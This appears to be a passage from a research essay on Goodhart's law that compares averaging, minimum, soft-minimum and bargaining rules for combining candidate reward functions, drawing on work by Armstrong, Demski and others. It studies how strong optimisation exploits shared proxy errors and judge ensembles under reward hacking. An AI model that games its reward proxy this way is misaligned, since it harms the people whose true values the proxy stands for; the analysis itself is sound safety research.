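Averaging can also leave a plausible candidate reward with nothing, and Armstrong argues that this is sometimes right. In his example, a robot on a row of three squares can move one square or stay put each turn. One candidate reward gives it a point for each turn in the left square, and the other gives it a point for each turn in the right square. The robot thinks the left candidate is 50.1 per cent likely to be correct and can't learn any more about which one is. If it maximises the average, it goes to the left square and stays there forever.

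Suppose there are 1,000 turns and the robot starts on the left. Staying there has an expected score of 501. Spending half the time on each side has an expected score of about 499.5, because crossing the middle takes a turn. Under the minimum rule the robot would split its time, since this guarantees at least 499 points under either candidate, whereas staying on the left scores 0 if the right-hand candidate is true. That guarantee seems worth a loss of 1.5 points in expected score.

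Armstrong answers that even a supporter of the right candidate should accept the mixture's policy in advance. Before anyone knows which candidate will be more probable, each has an even chance. Following the more probable one then gives the right candidate an expected 500 points, while an even split gives it about 499.5. Its supporter would object only after learning that the other candidate was more probable.

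This argument depends on returns being linear, so that the thousandth turn in a square is worth as much as the first. Armstrong thinks people fear such outcomes because they know their own values don't work this way. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both.

Even slightly diminishing returns change the robot's behaviour. Suppose that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points. The thousandth turn is then worth about 0.13 points. Armstrong adds a discount rate, which makes later turns count for a little less and so gives the robot a reason to act now. He reports that the best policy then visits both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero.

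"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. If the left candidate is 99 per cent likely, the robot must spend more than 10⁴² turns on the left before a first turn on the right becomes more valuable than another on the left. If the probabilities are nearly equal, this happens almost at once. Mild diminishing returns therefore protect candidates that are about as likely as their rivals, but do almost nothing in practice for unlikely ones.

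Armstrong concludes that people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects under four conditions:

- The system averages all the candidates instead of maximising only the most likely one. In the row of squares the two policies agree, but in general they don't, because some actions serve several candidates.
- The ideal reward is among the candidates and has not lost probability for a bad reason. A preference for simple rewards would be one such reason, since the ideal reward is probably complicated.
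- The candidates are normalised, so that the system doesn't put all its effort into whichever one is easiest to satisfy or has the largest numbers.
- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the candidates include them.

He thinks the second condition is the hardest to meet. When it fails, he no longer recommends plain averaging and says designers should make the ideal reward more probable or, as a second best, force the system to be fairer among the candidates. This is a significant concession to the minimum, because designers will often have to work with simple candidates. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski goes further and denies that averaging fully solves even the regressional variant.

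The result also depends on how much the candidates conflict. Suppose the robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 points a turn under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right one. The average there is 0.60, against 0.501 in the left square, so a robot maximising the average chooses the compromise without any special rule for fairness. But if another square is worth 1.5 under the left candidate and −0.1 under the right one, its average is 0.70, and the robot chooses that instead. Armstrong expects lopsided outcomes like this when the candidates are opposed, as when one rewards many flourishing lives and the other rewards only preventing suffering.

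### What a system can infer from its proxy's failures

A system can become more cautious without using a minimum if it has some information about how its proxy fails. *All I know is Goodhart* considers the least information it could have. Let V be the proxy and V + W the true utility. If every possible W is as likely as −W, the errors cancel out and the system maximises V.

People who worry about Goodhart's law believe something stronger, that maximising the proxy leaves them worse off than some default policy. For this to be true, the error has to fall by more than the proxy rises. If an error W meets this condition, −W can't, so the errors no longer cancel out. Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes, while true utility might be the number of real nails. With the opposite error, true utility would be twice the number of metal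 pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would take seriously as a goal.

Suppose, for example, that the default policy has a proxy score of 0 and an error of 0. The proxy-maximising policy scores 10, and its error is equally likely to be −20, −5, 5 or 20. Its expected true utility is 10, so the system chooses this policy. If the system then learns that maximising the proxy is worse than the default, only the error of −20 is still possible. The expected true utility drops to −10, and the system stays with the default.

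One commenter pointed out that the system could choose a different policy with almost the same proxy score. Suppose this policy scores 9.9 and its error is unrelated to the error of the proxy-maximising policy. Its expected true utility is still 9.9, so the system chooses it and may do just as much harm. If the errors are related, so that the new policy's expected error is half that of the proxy-maximising policy, or −10, its expected true utility is −0.1 and the system stays with the default. The result therefore depends on assumptions about how errors at similar policies are related. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information can't help too much.

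A system with more information can do better. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that loses a point for each turn it takes to reach a flag. At first it runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over babies, and the robot crushes some vases instead, because it avoids only what the designers told it to avoid.

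Armstrong treats the instruction about babies as an example of what people value. The robot generalises from some hand-labelled objects and estimates that people care about one unknown object in six, each worth 10 points, a tenth as much as a baby. Crushing an unknown object therefore lowers the expected score by 10 × 1/6, or about 1.67 points. The robot's best route takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of about −12.33.

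The robot can also correct its designers' overconfidence. Suppose people turn out to care about one object in three. The designers first estimate one in twelve, then raise it to one in nine after some accidents, and finally to one in six. The robot notices that they keep underestimating and moves to one in three by itself. The two-object route now has an expected score of about −15.67, so the robot takes a longer route that crosses only one object. Its choices before and after the change would both make sense if the longer route took 11 turns, with an expected score of −12.67 at one in six and −14.33 at one in three.

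If every object matters under one candidate, the minimum rule scores the two-object route at −29 under either estimate. Evidence about how common valuable objects are doesn't change that score unless it rules the candidate out completely. The mixture makes the robot more careful as the evidence of danger grows. This also answers part of the worry about untrustworthy probabilities, because here the robot can learn the direction of the errors.

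But the robot has information about what kind of mistake to look for. Armstrong notes that people might care about only one object of each type, or might value some objects only in pairs, and that they may not have thought of other possibilities at all. He describes his plan for handling these cases as aspirational and underdeveloped. In the comments, he says that no Bayesian framework describes well a system that draws its own line between acceptable and unacceptable worlds. Commenter Wei Dai worried that permanent uncertainty could waste vast resources on things people don't value.

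### The soft minimum is a transformed average

The disagreement between the soft minimum and the mixture is narrower than it first appears. The value of the soft minimum, −T log( Σ pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/T) ), falls whenever the sum inside the logarithm rises. The action with the highest soft minimum is therefore the action with the smallest Σ pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/T), which is also the action with the largest

Σ pᵢ (−exp(−uᵢ/T))

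A system that maximises the soft minimum behaves exactly like one that maximises a probability-weighted average (a Bayesian mixture) of the candidate rewards, with each score uᵢ replaced by −exp(−uᵢ/T).

Multiplying the transformed score by T and adding T doesn't change the ranking. The result, T(1 − exp(−u/T)), is T times the exponential score that Smith and colleagues use. Small scores hardly change. The curve is concave, so each further point of gain adds less than the one before, and each further point of loss subtracts more. The table applies this formula to the scores of A and B.

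| | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 12 becomes | 1.00 | 6.99 | 11.31 |
| A score of 3 becomes | 0.95 | 2.59 | 2.96 |
| A score of −6 becomes | −402.43 | −8.22 | −6.18 |
| Transformed average of A | −133.49 | 0.45 | 2.69 |
| Transformed average of B | 0.89 | 2.07 | 2.31 |

As before, B wins at T = 1 and T = 10, and A wins at T = 100. The table also shows that anyone who defends the soft minimum at T = 1 as an average must believe that a loss of 6 is about 400 times as bad as a gain of 12 is good.

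The soft minimum has a floor because no transformed score can exceed T, so a gain under one candidate reward can't make up for an unlimited loss under another. In an ordinary weighted average with unbounded scores, a large enough gain under one candidate can outweigh any finite loss under another. A supporter of averaging can get a similar floor only by limiting how much the gains under each candidate count.

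Much of the dispute is therefore about which concave transform, if any, is justified. *Knightian uncertainty* argues that caution belongs in the utility numbers. Its narrator prefers a guaranteed $100 to a bet that pays slightly more on average but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $898. If the same numbers were units of utility, the narrator would take the bet, because those units already account for how bad the loss would be. Applying a concave transform to them would count the same caution twice.

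That objection is convincing if the candidates' scores are utilities in this strict sense, but learned rewards often aren't. They may be ratings that put outcomes in roughly the right order without measuring how large a risk people would take to move from one to another. The scores may then need some transform, but this doesn't show that the transform should be exponential or that T should be 1.

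*The reverse Goodhart problem* considers a system that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person, a concave proxy, when the true utility is average welfare, which is linear. Armstrong argues that under strong optimisation the true utility can then rise faster than the proxy, the opposite of the usual Goodhart failure. The system would still do less good than one that maximised average welfare. A commenter added that maximising a score, its logarithm or its exponential leads to the same actions when outcomes are certain. For the same reason, the transform in the soft minimum makes no difference when there is only one candidate and no other uncertainty.

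The equivalence needs care when an action's result also depends on luck. Applying the transform to each possible result gives an ordinary expected utility that is cautious about everything, including luck, whereas taking the soft minimum of the candidates' expected scores gives a rule that is cautious only about which candidate is true.

*Knightian uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a game. The player faces one of two boxes and doesn't know which. In either box, drawer A loses $1,000 with 99 per cent probability and otherwise pays so much that its average payoff is $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. Drawer B always pays $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. Someone who maximises the minimum expected payoff picks drawer A, because its worse average is $3 and drawer B's is $2, and so almost always loses $1,000.

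If the boxes stand for two equally likely candidates and each dollar is a point, drawer A also has the higher soft minimum of expected scores at T = 1, 3.57 against 2.69. Drawer A comes out far worse if we average the transformed score of every possible result, because the transformation turns a loss of 1,000 into an enormous penalty. A designer who wants protection against bad luck as well as mistaken candidates should therefore transform the results before averaging them.

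### When an opponent chooses the true variables

A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* challenges the idea that averaging is always enough, comparing the necessary variables to the places in a minefield where an opponent has laid mines.

Suppose there are ten separate routes and one mine that always works. A driver who thinks each route is equally likely to be mined sees the same risk on all of them, and may always take the shortest. An opponent who can predict this will put the mine there, and the vehicle will blow up every time. If the driver instead picks a route at random, with equal chances, the risk is one in ten wherever the mine is. The minimum rule recommends this random choice when the driver applies it to the expected result for each possible mine position. Worst-case reasoning is clearly better here than averaging with fixed probabilities.

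However, the problem comes more from the fixed probabilities than from averaging. If the driver knows that the opponent can predict any settled habit but not a random draw, the driver should expect to meet the mine on a settled route, but only one time in ten on a route chosen at random. Maximising expected utility then also favours choosing at random. *Knightian uncertainty* makes the same general point, that a Bayesian becomes defensive on learning that there is a real adversary. The minimum still has a practical advantage if the driver can't model the opponent well enough to work out the probabilities.

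For candidate rewards, the reply applies only in limited cases, such as when someone can tamper with the training data or feedback after working out how the system will respond. In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski mentions another possible adversary, an optimiser with its own goals that arises inside the system's search. Usually there is no adversary, and a system that assumed one would guard against many candidate rewards that the evidence makes very unlikely.

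Demski adds that worst-case reasoning can be useful even without a real opponent. A guarantee that a system will do well under every possibility has the same form as a guarantee that it will do well against any strategy an opponent might choose. Some designers may accept a lower average to get such a guarantee.

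## The objection that all candidates can be wrong together

A guarantee that covers every candidate may fail if the true utility is not among them. Suppose the system in the earlier example can also take a fourth action, J, which scores 9, 8 and 8 under the three candidates but has a true utility of −20. J has a minimum of 8 and an average of 8.33, and its soft minimum lies between the two at any temperature. No other action has a minimum above 2 or an average above 3, so all three rules choose J.

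This can happen only if the true utility is not among the candidates. If it were, J's true utility would be at least 8. For example, a system meant to make people happy might have candidates that count happy captions, smiling faces, and people who say yes when asked whether they are happy. An action that forces everyone to smile, hold up a happy caption and say yes does very well under all three, however miserable the people are.

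Changing the formula doesn't help much. The first candidate still scores A highest, at 12, so an average that gave that candidate nearly all the weight would choose A instead of J, but the third candidate scores A as harmful. If A is unavailable, every candidate scores J highest, and any rule that accepts a unanimous first choice must pick J, including the minimum, the soft minimum at any temperature, the median, and an average with any weights. To avoid J, a system needs a reason from outside the formula to distrust a unanimous ranking.

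### Demski's case against the mixture

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski starts from what he calls a loose intuition. If it isn't safe to optimise a proxy that is only roughly right, it isn't safe to optimise an average of several such proxies either, because the average is also only roughly right. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation pressure, but he would expect it to fail about as badly under enough pressure.

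The usual defence of averaging is that once designers have assigned probabilities to the possibilities, they can't do better than maximise expected value. Demski accepts this if the true utility is drawn from that distribution, or if the probabilities express exactly what the designers believe. He doubts that a working system would meet either condition. The system is a small part of the world it is modelling, so the world is far more complicated than any hypothesis it can represent. If none of its hypotheses is true, its beliefs may keep oscillating indefinitely as new evidence comes in. He also questions whether human preferences form a single true utility function.

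Averaging can leave the true utility with nothing even when it is on the list, as happens to the less probable candidate in Armstrong's robot example. Demski concludes that, without further assumptions, a candidate needs more than half the weight to guarantee that the system considers it at all. A weight of 0.4 sets the rate at which the system trades that candidate against the others, but does not reserve 40 per cent of the resources for it.

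Demski gives more credit to calibration. A learner is calibrated if its estimates match the results on average, so that options it scores at 0.9 turn out to be worth about 0.9. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this when the true hypothesis isn't among those the learner considers. Demski imagines a system whose options with scores above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would correct for this pattern by lowering those scores, and might then choose an option scored at 0.989 instead. This deals with much of regressional Goodhart, but it requires a record of similar cases, which a system that has never tried anything like J doesn't have.

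One commenter proposed that the system should check with a human overseer if even one plausible candidate scores a plan very badly. Demski replied that the overseer's answer has only limited value, and that some disagreements will remain after the system has gathered all the evidence it can. Under this proposal, the system would ask about action A, whose scores range from 12 down to −6. The more basic problem is that it would not ask about J, because no candidate scores J badly.

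Demski himself nearly describes J. He argues that plans resembling the training data can score only up to a limit, and that strange plans far outnumber familiar ones, so a strong search is likely to end up among the strange ones. He grants that the search might find a plan there that scores better under every candidate, but he would still trust those scores less because the plan is outside the range of the data.

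The same commenter suggested that, before acting on a very unusual plan, the system should try to invent a new candidate that fits all the data and makes the plan a disaster. I think this is the most useful suggestion in the exchange, because it changes the list of candidates instead of the formula. In the forced-smiles example, a candidate that counts only voluntary smiles would fit the old data and veto J. But someone can invent a candidate that makes almost any new plan a disaster, including good ones. The designers then have to decide which inventions are plausible, as they did with the bank balance and the Bitcoin blockchain.

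### Armstrong's replies, and what applies to a minimum

Armstrong agreed in the comments that his approach needs realizability, meaning that the correct reward must be among the candidates. He planned to ensure this by defining human values as the result of a constructive process, in which fixed assumptions determine how each observation changes the estimate of what people value. The correct reward is then a candidate by definition, as long as the list of candidates is large enough to include everything the process could produce. Demski preferred methods that would work without such a list, because designers may not be able to build one.

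Armstrong also argued that the system does not have to foresee every future problem, as long as its values would let it recognise a problem when it arises. That would be enough to stop J if at least one candidate gave a low score to forced smiles when they came up, even though nobody had thought of them in advance.

His third reply was that the threshold of one half applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable causes very steep losses, as with his disaster variables, maximising the average will not readily sacrifice it for moderate gains elsewhere. This reply is good when some candidate reflects the loss, but no candidate reflects what is wrong with J.

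Demski himself gave another argument for averaging. The more probable candidates all generalise from the same data, so they should agree about a lot, and it should be hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing the others. He added that this did not seem "quite helpful enough". Learning from the same data also makes the candidates likely to be wrong in the same way if the data are misleading in some respect.

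Only one of Demski's main objections, the threshold of one half, does not apply to the minimum, because the minimum ignores the candidates' weights. This makes Armstrong's massive list less of a problem in one respect. With a million equally likely candidates, the floor of the soft minimum at T = 1 is still −13.8. But under the strict minimum, some candidate on such a long list would rule out almost any useful action.

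The rest of Demski's case applies to both rules. The lowest of several wrong scores is also a proxy, and taking a minimum doesn't make past calibration any more informative about J. The minimum's guarantee doesn't apply to J either, because every candidate scores J too high.

### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

To see what the choice of rule can and can't do, it helps to split each score into three parts:

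uᵢ(a) = u(a) + s(a) + eᵢ(a)

Here u(a) is the true utility of action a, s(a) is the error that all the candidates share, and eᵢ(a) is the independent error of candidate i. The candidates overrate J by 29, 28 and 28. If we take the shared error to be their average, 28.33, the independent errors are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33.

Adding the same number to every candidate's score raises the average, the minimum and the soft minimum by that number. All three rules therefore maximise u(a) + s(a) plus some combination of the independent errors. The choice of rule changes only that combination, so none of them reduces the shared error s(a).

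*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to panels of automated judges, which are reward models or language models that score answers. If n judges share an error with variance S, and each also has an independent error with variance V, the error of their average score has variance S + V/n. Their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is V(n − 1)/n.

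S does not appear in the second formula. With S = 0.25 and V = 1, going from five judges to a hundred reduces the variance of the average's error from 0.45 to 0.26, but no number of judges brings it below 0.25. Judges can agree closely because they are all right or all making the same mistake. They can also disagree a lot while their average is fairly accurate.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't distinguish these cases. Suppose we add any function h, which assigns a number to each action, to the supposed true utility and subtract it from the supposed shared error. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does any statistic calculated from the scores. Their version requires h to average zero across the possible answers, which keeps the errors centred as their model assumes.

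The scores (9, 8, 8) could therefore belong to an excellent action worth 8.33 with no shared error, or to J. The proof doesn't depend on how the system combines the scores, so it applies to both the minimum and the soft minimum. Finding the shared error requires either extra assumptions about its structure or an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor.

Some tasks have a good anchor, such as a program that checks answers to school maths problems. If the anchor is itself a fallible judge, subtracting its score from every judge's score puts the same noise into every estimated error, where it looks exactly like an error that the judges share. Two anchors can solve this problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to those of the judges, because the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors then leaves out the anchors' noise. In a simulation where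 the correct variance was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 of it at every noise level.

Real anchors worked less well. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Open-ended prompts have no exact checker, so either judge could be used as the standard of quality, yet the two tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

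### How a shared error grows with search

If the shared error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of each candidate's independent error, its one-in-a-million level is about 2.4. Even this fairly small shared error has a higher level than the independent errors of five candidates, which reached 2.13 under the average and 1.53 under the minimum. (Relative to a typical action, the level for the minimum is 2.7, slightly above that of the shared error.) When both kinds of error are present, the level rises to about 3.2 for the average and 2.5 for the minimum.

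Afrin and Shihab prove a general limit on the damage. The system draws K answers and picks the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the average's error, and assume that the tails of the error are no thicker than those of a normal distribution with that variance. For any positive number λ, the expected value of the largest error among the K answers is at most

log K / λ + λv/2

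Setting λ to √(2 log K / v) gives the tightest limit, √(2v log K). Apart from any constant offset in the scores, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most this much in expectation. The chosen answer falls short of the best available one by at most twice this limit.

The upper limit on the expected largest error grows very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. For a shared error with standard deviation 0.5, it is 2.6 at a million answers and 3.7 at a trillion. The expected largest error can be smaller than this, but it approaches the limit when the errors are normal and independent from one answer to the next.

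Afrin and Shihab prove this result for averages with fixed weights, but much of it extends to the minimum. An action's minimum score is never higher than its average score, so it can't overstate the true utility by more than the average does. The first limit therefore applies unchanged. The second gets looser, because the minimum can miss the best action if a single candidate underrates it. If w is the variance of one candidate's total error and n is the number of candidates, the expected loss is at most

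√(2v log K) + √(2w log(nK))

For five candidates with the errors above and a million actions, this gives 9.7, compared with 7.1 for the average. The same limits apply to the soft minimum, because it lies between the minimum and the average.

These figures would be fairly reassuring if we could rely on the assumption about the tails. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a search would need about 10⁶⁹⁷ actions before the first limit reached J's shared error of 28.33. An action like J would therefore have to come from a region where the errors follow a different distribution, as in extremal Goodhart, or from a distribution with much thicker tails. The minimum's large advantage with thick-tailed errors disappears if the candidates share those errors.

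The limit also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors are still centred on zero, with the same control on their tails, given everything the system has seen. A system that keeps moving towards whatever scored well last time could easily break this condition. Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover training that breaks it.

They give a second guarantee that applies to any aggregation rule fixed in advance, including the minimum. It replaces the assumption about the tails with a known range for the scores, and uses two anchors to estimate the variance of the rule's error. On the one real task that qualified, a set of maths problems, the guarantee was valid but useless, because every limit was the widest that the range of scores allowed. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically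 0.017. They estimate that a useful result would take around 100,000 pairs.

### Features that no candidate mentions

Candidates can share an error by all leaving out the same thing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world with limited resources and several attributes, all of which people want more of. The system's proxy includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

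The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its lowest value, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy score, so the system can't have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that ranks online content. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two start at 7, for a total of 16. If none of the four can go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to 7.07 and drives the other two to zero. The total falls to 14.1, while the best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

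Adding candidates doesn't change the proof if they all omit the same attribute. Suppose no candidate includes community well-being. The system can reduce well-being slightly and raise every attribute that any candidate includes. All the scores go up, and so do their average, minimum and soft minimum. If even one candidate includes well-being, the minimum may protect it, because that candidate's score will eventually become the lowest as well-being falls. This is an advantage over the average, but it depends on someone having thought to include well-being.

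A second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Maximising any incomplete proxy can then push true utility below any level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition, known as compactness, is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because maximising a proxy can do some good even when the condition holds. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Maximising the proxy, which is x alone, raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero. True utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone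 who starts at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and maximising a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. The weaker one is that at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value in every best feasible state. If this holds, maximising the proxy never leads to a best state. The stronger one, which he calls Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is now above its lowest value, and any feasible state in which that feature falls to its lowest value is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximising the proxy must eventually do more harm than leaving things alone.

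Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging the minimum, because it and the guarantee in favour of the minimum both use doing nothing as the baseline. If the condition holds for a feature that every candidate omits, and the system optimises as far as it can, the guarantee fails. The condition seems plausible for many things people value. A university department that counts publications could tolerate papers that were slightly less original, but it would probably be worse off with no originality, however many papers it published. Adding citations and grant income as candidates wouldn't necessarily help. Neth notes that even a set of proxies can miss important features if nobody can measure them.

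All these results concern the long run, and Neth points out that they don't show how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can in theory avoid the harm by regularly changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes to which true utility is most and least sensitive, while holding the other attributes constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, which would leave little need for a proxy.

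### When a small error becomes a disaster

The idea that human values are fragile makes these errors sound inevitable. On this view, optimising the world very hard for slightly wrong values leads to a future with almost nothing of value. Whether that is true depends on which values count as slightly wrong.

Suppose the system's overall score for every action is within 1 point of the action's true utility. The score of the truly best action is then at most 1 point too low, and the score of the chosen action is at most 1 point too high. The chosen action can therefore be at most 2 points worse than the best one, however hard the system searches. This guarantee holds for the average, the minimum and the soft minimum if every candidate is within 1 point of the true utility for every action, so a disaster like J can happen only if at least one candidate is badly wrong about some action.

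Training usually shows only that a proxy is accurate on most cases, or on cases like those in the data. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a post about research by Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research, studies these weaker guarantees. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent agrees. The fourth causes a crash, which people value at 0 and the agent at 1. The agent therefore chooses the crash, even though it is right about 75 per cent of the combinations.

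The post gives a similar result for continuous worlds. However small the permitted rate of disagreement, some proxy passes the test and still leads a strong optimiser to the worst possible state. This proxy matches the true values except for a very narrow spike at their lowest point. A sampling test will almost always miss the spike, but an optimiser that searches everywhere will find it. According to the post, a strict limit on the error at every point would rule out the worst cases, but designers probably could not enforce one in practice.

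Including every valuable attribute is not enough either. In another example, a restaurant's agent is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its owners value both too, but the proxy reward may trade one for the other at a different rate. Some proxies that increase with both attributes still lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. A minimum over several candidates would tend to favour a compromise if their rates differed, but not if they all had the same lopsided rate.

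Errors can also build up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward M by reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each turn spent at an intermediate step. Reaching the goal gives a low average reward because of the long wait afterwards, whereas staying at the intermediate step gives M/20 every turn, so the agent stays there and never pursues the goal. The guarantee from the previous example still holds, since an error of M/20 per turn can reduce the true average by at most M/10. But whether an error is small depends on how much true reward the system could achieve. Here the best possible true average is less than M/20, so the agent can lose all of it without violating the guarantee.

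The amount of harm also depends on what people value. Most strange futures may be acceptable if people mainly want to prevent something specific that those futures don't contain, such as intense suffering, but a strange future is much more likely to lack something essential if people want many different things at once. Harm also depends on how hard the system searches. A system that pursues only paperclips would be useless to people even if it searched only moderately hard, but one with a slightly wrong definition of helpfulness might behave well until it began considering very unusual actions. Candidates that learned from good data are probably more like the second system, which suggests that their shared errors will often stay small in familiar situations.

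None of this establishes how likely a disaster is. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* proves only that catastrophic proxies exist, and says that its narrow spikes are unnatural and may never arise in real training. Treating simpler proxies as more likely doesn't settle the probability, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe them. The post reports that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

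## Bargaining and voting among the candidates

J scores higher than doing nothing under every candidate, so a negotiation among the candidates would approve it too. Bargaining is a proposal for cases where the candidates disagree. The designers treat each candidate as a party that can refuse an agreement, and work out what the parties would agree to. Most work on this idea comes from moral philosophy, where the parties are moral theories and the question is how to act without knowing which theory is right.

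Suppose J is unavailable and the system in the running example can take a new action C, which scores (8, 2, 1). The other actions are A at (12, 3, −6), B at (3, 2, 2) and the default N at (0, 0, 0). C is much better than B under the first candidate and slightly worse under the third.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. With N as the disagreement point, a party's gain from an action is the action's score for that party. The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the largest product of gains, among those under which no party loses. A is excluded because the third party would lose under it. The product is 8 × 2 × 1 = 16 for C and 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 for B, so C wins.

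In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter goods. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so their total would rise from 17 to 18 but their product would fall from 60 to 56. An extra unit of gain raises the product more when it goes to whoever has gained less so far.

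Nash derived the rule from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. A survey by Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

- Pareto optimality: no other option is better for one party without being worse for another.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's side, all parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's scores doesn't change the agreement.
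- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the parties stick with it.

Only the Nash solution meets all four. To prove this for two parties, we first rescale the scores so that the option with the largest product of gains has gains of (1, 1). No available option can then have a total gain above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would push the product above 1. We can therefore add options to make the set symmetric while keeping every total at 2 or below. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require choosing (1, 1) from this larger set, and by contraction independence it must also be chosen from the original set.

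The proof relies on lotteries, which Nash counts as options. If the system can randomise, the best agreement in the running example is a 70 per cent chance of C and a 30 per cent chance of B, which gives expected gains of (6.5, 2, 1.3) and a product of 16.9.

The main attraction of the Nash product for candidate rewards is that it is scale invariant. Multiplying one candidate's scores by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the ranking stays the same. The same change can alter the ranking by average or by minimum. If we divide the first candidate's scores by ten, B becomes (0.3, 2, 2) and C becomes (0.8, 2, 1). The option with the highest average changes from C to B, and the option with the highest minimum changes from B to C, but C still has the highest Nash product.

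### From the average to the minimum

The average, the Nash product and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means. If gᵢ is candidate i's gain and pᵢ its probability, the power mean with exponent r is

(Σ pᵢ gᵢʳ)^(1/r)

When r = 1, the power mean is the average. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the product of the gains, each raised to the power pᵢ. With equal probabilities, the geometric mean ranks actions exactly as the Nash product does. As r falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the smallest gain.

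| Exponent r | B | C | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2.33 | 3.67 | C |
| 0 (Nash product) | 2.29 | 2.52 | C |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2.25 | 1.85 | B |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 2 | 1 | B |

The power mean's choice changes at an exponent of about −0.28, whatever the units of the scores. The soft minimum is not a power mean, because it uses exponentials of the scores. Its choice switches from B to C when T reaches about 2.2, and that threshold depends on the units.

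In bargaining theory, maximising the smallest gain is called the egalitarian solution, which goes back to *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977). It treats one party's points as comparable with another's, so it isn't scale invariant. Its advantage over the Nash product is that new options never make any party worse off. Under the Nash product, the parties would have settled on B before C became available, and the third party would have gained 2. Once C is available, and without lotteries, the third party gains only 1. A system that maximises the Nash product and keeps discovering new actions could therefore do steadily worse by one of its candidates, though never worse than the default.

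The Nash solution also maximises both the average and the minimum score when each candidate's scores are in the right units. In the running example, we can divide each candidate's scores by its expected gain under the lottery, which is 6.5, 2 or 1.3 depending on the candidate. The lottery then gives every candidate 1, and no option has a higher average or minimum.

### Weights, copies and the disagreement point

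Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash solution to moral theories and use a person's degree of belief in each theory as its exponent. Maximising this weighted product is the same as maximising

Σ pᵢ log gᵢ

This is a weighted average of transformed scores, like the soft minimum. The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the rule avoids leaving any candidate with no gain.

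Suppose two candidates compete for a fixed budget and each gains in proportion to its share. If the first has probability p and gets a share x, the rule maximises p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x), which is largest when x = p. A weight of 0.4 therefore reserves 40 per cent of the resources. Demski pointed out that the average fails to do this. Armstrong's robot would spend about 501 of its 1,000 turns on the left and 499 on the right. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already use something like this proportional approach to distribute billions of dollars.

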